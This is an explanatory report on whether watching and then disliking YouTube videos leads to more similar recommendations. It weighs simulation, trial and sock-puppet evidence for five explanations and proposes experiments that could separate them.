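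Watching and then disliking a video brings more of the same if the view adds more similar recommendations than the dislike removes. If a dislike removes a fraction c of the similar videos that would have followed the view, then D = (1 − c)W, and there is a net increase when W/I is greater than 1/(1 − c). With the 61% cut from Google's simulation, watching would have to multiply similar recommendations by more than 2.5. With the 12% cut from Mozilla's trial, a multiple of 1.14 would be enough.

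Nobody has published how much a single view adds. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, watching 40 videos on a topic raised its average share of the homepage from 7% to 28.5%. If each video contributed equally, one would add about half a percentage point, or 8% of the starting share, and even a dislike that cut the share by only 12% would more than cancel it. But the first video on a new subject may well add more than the fortieth, in which case a weak dislike might not offset it.

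There are at least five ways in which people could come to see more of what they dislike, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube rewards the dislike itself | More similar videos after watching and disliking than after watching alone | Contradicted for the average user |
| Opening a video to dislike it counts as interest | More similar videos than after ignoring it | Not supported for very short views; untested on YouTube for long ones |
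| The view stays in the watch history | Deleting the view works better than disliking the video | Supported, but nobody has isolated the effect |
| The dislike changes what other people see | Other viewers get the video more often, or less often | YouTube indicates less often; no published measurement |
| People dislike videos on subjects they often watch | Similar videos keep coming even if YouTube never receives the dislike | Supported, but its share of the complaints is unknown |

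### A reward for the dislike itself

YouTube's engineers would have no obvious reason to give predicted dislikes a positive weight, but a model trained to predict what people watch could still learn that people who dislike a video often go on to watch similar ones. Someone who bothers to dislike a tennis video, for example, probably cares about tennis and might watch more of it.

Google's simulation tested this almost directly. The version that received dislikes only as an input feature could have learned that a dislike predicts either more interest or less. It recommended about 23% fewer similar videos after a dislike, and Wang and colleagues concluded that dislikes reflect real dissatisfaction. This is strong evidence that disliking a video did not bring more of the same in that model, though other parts of the system could behave differently.

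Mozilla's trial covered the whole system. It measured a 12% reduction in bad recommendations for dislikes, which is too close to the margin of error to prove that they help but makes a substantial average increase very unlikely. TechRadar nevertheless told readers that, at their worst, YouTube's tools increase the number of unwanted videos. Some participants had that impression, and one told Mozilla that things seemed to get worse the more negative feedback they gave. But none of the four groups whose feedback reached YouTube had a higher rate of bad recommendations than the control group.

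Disliking appeared to backfire in one group of simulated accounts. After Political Right accounts disliked videos they had already watched, the topic's share of their watch-page recommendations rose from 22% to 42%, or from 11 videos to 21 out of 50. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the control accounts also saw a rise, from 10 videos to 15. In the other three topics combined, the disliking accounts went from 48 on-topic videos to 47 out of 150. On the homepage, accounts that disliked watched videos did better than the controls in all four topics.

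An average can hide viewers whose dislikes mean something different. YouTube says the importance of each signal depends on the viewer. In its example, someone shares every video, including those they rate one or two stars, so the system learns to give their shares little weight. It could presumably also learn to give little weight to dislikes from someone who watches angry political videos to the end every night and dislikes them all. Ignoring those dislikes wouldn't make them count in favor of similar videos, but nothing would then offset the hours of watch time.

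### The view that comes with a dislike

Some viewers avoid opening videos because they fear YouTube will recommend more like them. One participant in the study of *OtherTube* skipped an interesting video about Netscape, the early web browser, for this reason. The fear is sensible, since YouTube describes a click as a strong sign that the viewer will be satisfied. If Ruth opens a concert video she would otherwise have ignored just so she can dislike it, she still sends that signal.

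YouTube tells creators that its system learns from the videos people ignore as well as those they watch or dismiss. By opening the concert video, Ruth gives up whatever small negative signal she would have sent by scrolling past. Her dislike has to make up for that lost signal as well as for the click.

The closest test on YouTube used the simulated accounts that opened a recommended video, disliked it and left without watching. The fair comparison is with the accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

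| Topic | Change after opening and disliking | Change after only refreshing |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-Right | −12 points | +2 points |
| Antitheism | −28 points | +6 points |
| Political Left | −8 points | +14 points |
| Political Right | +8 points | +10 points |

The accounts that opened and disliked videos did better in every topic, though only slightly on the political right. This comparison is informal because Liu and colleagues tested each group against its own starting point rather than against the controls, and each cell had only five accounts. Still, if opening a video did more harm than the dislike did good, these accounts should have done worse.

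The scripts left immediately, which probably helped. YouTube illustrates watch time with a tennis fan who watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of match analysis. The system infers that the highlights were more valuable to the fan. A viewer who dislikes a video and closes it at once therefore risks little. Watching for 20 minutes before disliking it is a much stronger sign of interest, and no published experiment on YouTube has compared disliking a video after a long watch with ignoring it.

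On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues' clones saw far less of a topic after watching videos about it and clicking "Not interested" than after skipping them. But in the YouTube experiment, dislikes had much less effect than "Not interested", so a dislike on YouTube might not outweigh a full view.

Mozilla's trial can't help with this question, because its participants could send a dislike without the view that normally comes with it.

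### What stays in the watch history

Ruth may have opened the concert because she wanted to watch it, and disliked it only at the end. It is now in her watch history, which is YouTube's main source for her homepage. If YouTube still counts that entry as interest after the dislike, removing it should work better than disliking the video.

Deletion was more effective than disliking in both outside experiments, by 77% to 45% on the simulated accounts' homepages and by 29% to 12% in Mozilla's trial. In Mozilla's trial, the gap between the underlying rates was larger than the rough margin of error.

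Google's live test is also consistent with this. Removing disliked videos from the history worked better than only marking them as disliked, and training the model on dislikes worked better still. A view can therefore weaken the effect of a later dislike, but by how much depends on how engineers build the model.

This means that Ruth gets more jazz than she would if YouTube discarded the view, not that the dislike itself brings more jazz. No one has published a test in which accounts dislike a video and then delete it from their history. Such a test would show how much of the view's influence remains after the dislike, but it would have to check that the deletion doesn't also cancel the dislike.

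### What other viewers see

People sometimes dislike a video to stop it spreading, and critics warn that this helps it spread. Creators instead fear that dislikes will limit a video's reach. When YouTube hid the dislike count, Tubefilter (2021) described coordinated "dislike attacks" as especially damaging because dislikes affect recommendations. Tubefilter gave no measurement of the damage, but if dislikes promoted videos, an attack would help the creator it targeted.

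In its FAQ for creators, YouTube says that likes and dislikes "somewhat" affect how a video is recommended, and that they are among hundreds of signals. It also says that the homepage ranks a video partly by how well it has interested and satisfied similar viewers. Ruth's dislike could therefore make the concert slightly less likely to reach other tennis fans, while her click and watch time could make it slightly more likely.

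Ritchie said that when many people dislike a video, many people will get fewer videos like it, which could just be the sum of their personal preferences. When the host of the vidIQ podcast suggested that dislikes mainly affect personalisation, Ritchie replied that the system would also detect if the audience was reporting negative feelings about a video. This implies a penalty that extends beyond those viewers' own recommendations, but Ritchie didn't say how large it is or how many dislikes it takes.

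An angry comment may be a better example of engagement that helps a video. YouTube lists comments among the ways people engage with content, and says that a video performs well if people click, watch or "positively engage". It doesn't explain whether an angry comment counts as positive. Someone who dislikes a video and then argues in the comments for half an hour could be offsetting the effect of the dislike.

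*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations led to videos with higher engagement, including likes and comments, and that the increase was much sharper for Shorts than for long videos. This is weak support for the engagement theory, because videos that YouTube recommends widely get more viewers, who leave more likes and comments. High engagement can therefore be a result of recommendation as well as a cause. The analysis of engagement also didn't cover dislikes, whose counts have been private since 2021.

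YouTube's 2018 Rewind video had about 19 million dislikes by 2021, more than any other video on the site. Its popularity isn't evidence that the dislikes promoted it, because a video has to reach an enormous audience to collect that many.

Hiding the dislike count changed what people saw but left the button working, so it was not a natural experiment in how dislikes affect recommendations. According to Popular Science's *Why YouTube is hiding dislikes on videos*, the company's researchers found that the dislike count did not affect views. That finding concerns whether seeing the count puts people off, not what the recommender does with dislikes.

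A later study by Freimane and colleagues at the University of Zurich found that female creators received 21% fewer dislikes after YouTube hid dislike counts, according to Tubefilter's *Want to know why YouTube hid dislikes?* (2024). Women who had been targets of dislike attacks also became more productive and got more positive feedback. They may have posted more because they felt less exposed, or because their videos reached friendlier audiences. Like the earlier study, this one doesn't establish whether fewer dislikes led YouTube to recommend their videos more.

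No published study seems to have changed the number of dislikes on a video and then measured how often YouTube showed it to other people. Given what YouTube says, dislikes are more likely to reduce a video's reach than increase it, but the size of any reduction is unknown.

### Disliking what you watch most

People can only dislike videos they come across, and YouTube mostly shows them subjects they already watch. Someone who has watched tennis for years has far more chances to dislike a bad tennis video than a bad plumbing video. If more tennis appears the day after they dislike one, it may be because of their viewing history rather than the dislike.

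YouTube gives the example of a frustrated tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps opening videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms. A fan who disliked each of these videos would be rejecting the format but would still want tennis. More tennis videos would then follow the dislikes, but the dislikes would not have caused them.

In usage data, people who dislike videos on a subject could therefore appear to get more of them than people who don't. People in Mozilla's control group kept getting videos similar to those they had rejected, even though the extension had sent YouTube no feedback.

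Chance adds to the impression that disliking a video brings more of the same. Suppose 2.3% of recommendations resemble a rejected video, as in Mozilla's control group, and each recommendation is independent. If viewers count the similar videos among 100 recommendations before a dislike and 100 after it, about 40% will count more afterwards even if the dislike has no effect. If the dislike prevents 12% of similar videos, about 35% will still count more afterwards and could wrongly conclude that it made things worse.

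### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could give many simulated accounts the same viewing history and wait for a video on a chosen topic to appear on the homepage. They would then randomly assign each account one of several ways to respond to the video. Each comparison in the table isolates a different part of what happens when someone dislikes a video.

| Group | Compared with | What the difference measures |
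|---|---|---|
| Watch, then dislike | Watch | The dislike itself |
| Watch | Ignore | The view |
| Watch, then dislike | Ignore | The whole act |
| Dislike without opening | Ignore | The dislike without a view |
| Watch, dislike, then delete | Watch, then dislike | The view that remains in the history |

The researchers should have some accounts leave the disliked video after a few seconds and others watch to the end, because watching and disliking a video could together reduce similar recommendations after a short view but increase them after a long one. They should also record recommendations immediately, a day later and a week later, in case the effect of the dislike fades sooner than the effect of the view.

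The experiment would need to be much larger than the one in 2022, which had five accounts per group. If a topic made up 28.5% of recommendations, an 80% chance of detecting a 12% cut in that share would require about 2,600 recommendations per group, or 260 accounts recording ten each. Even 260 accounts might not be enough, because recommendations to the same account tend to resemble each other.

Google could get a first answer more easily by adding a third copy of the user to its simulation, one that ignores the item, which would allow both comparisons.

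Measuring the effects on other viewers requires a separate test that randomises videos instead of accounts. For thousands of videos, YouTube could withhold a random half of each video's dislikes from the models that recommend it to other people. Outsiders would have to upload similar videos of their own, have accounts watch them all for the same length of time but dislike only half, and track how far each one spread. They would need their own videos because disliking other people's in bulk could harm the creators. Liu and colleagues considered this risk even for their small experiment, which added at most three negative signals to any video, and they cleared those signals afterwards.

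Measuring the role of coincidence requires real people, because scripts dislike only what they are programmed to dislike. Volunteers could use the dislike button as usual while a browser extension blocked a random half of their dislikes from reaching YouTube. Any rise in similar videos after a blocked dislike would have to come from something other than the dislike, such as the person's viewing habits.
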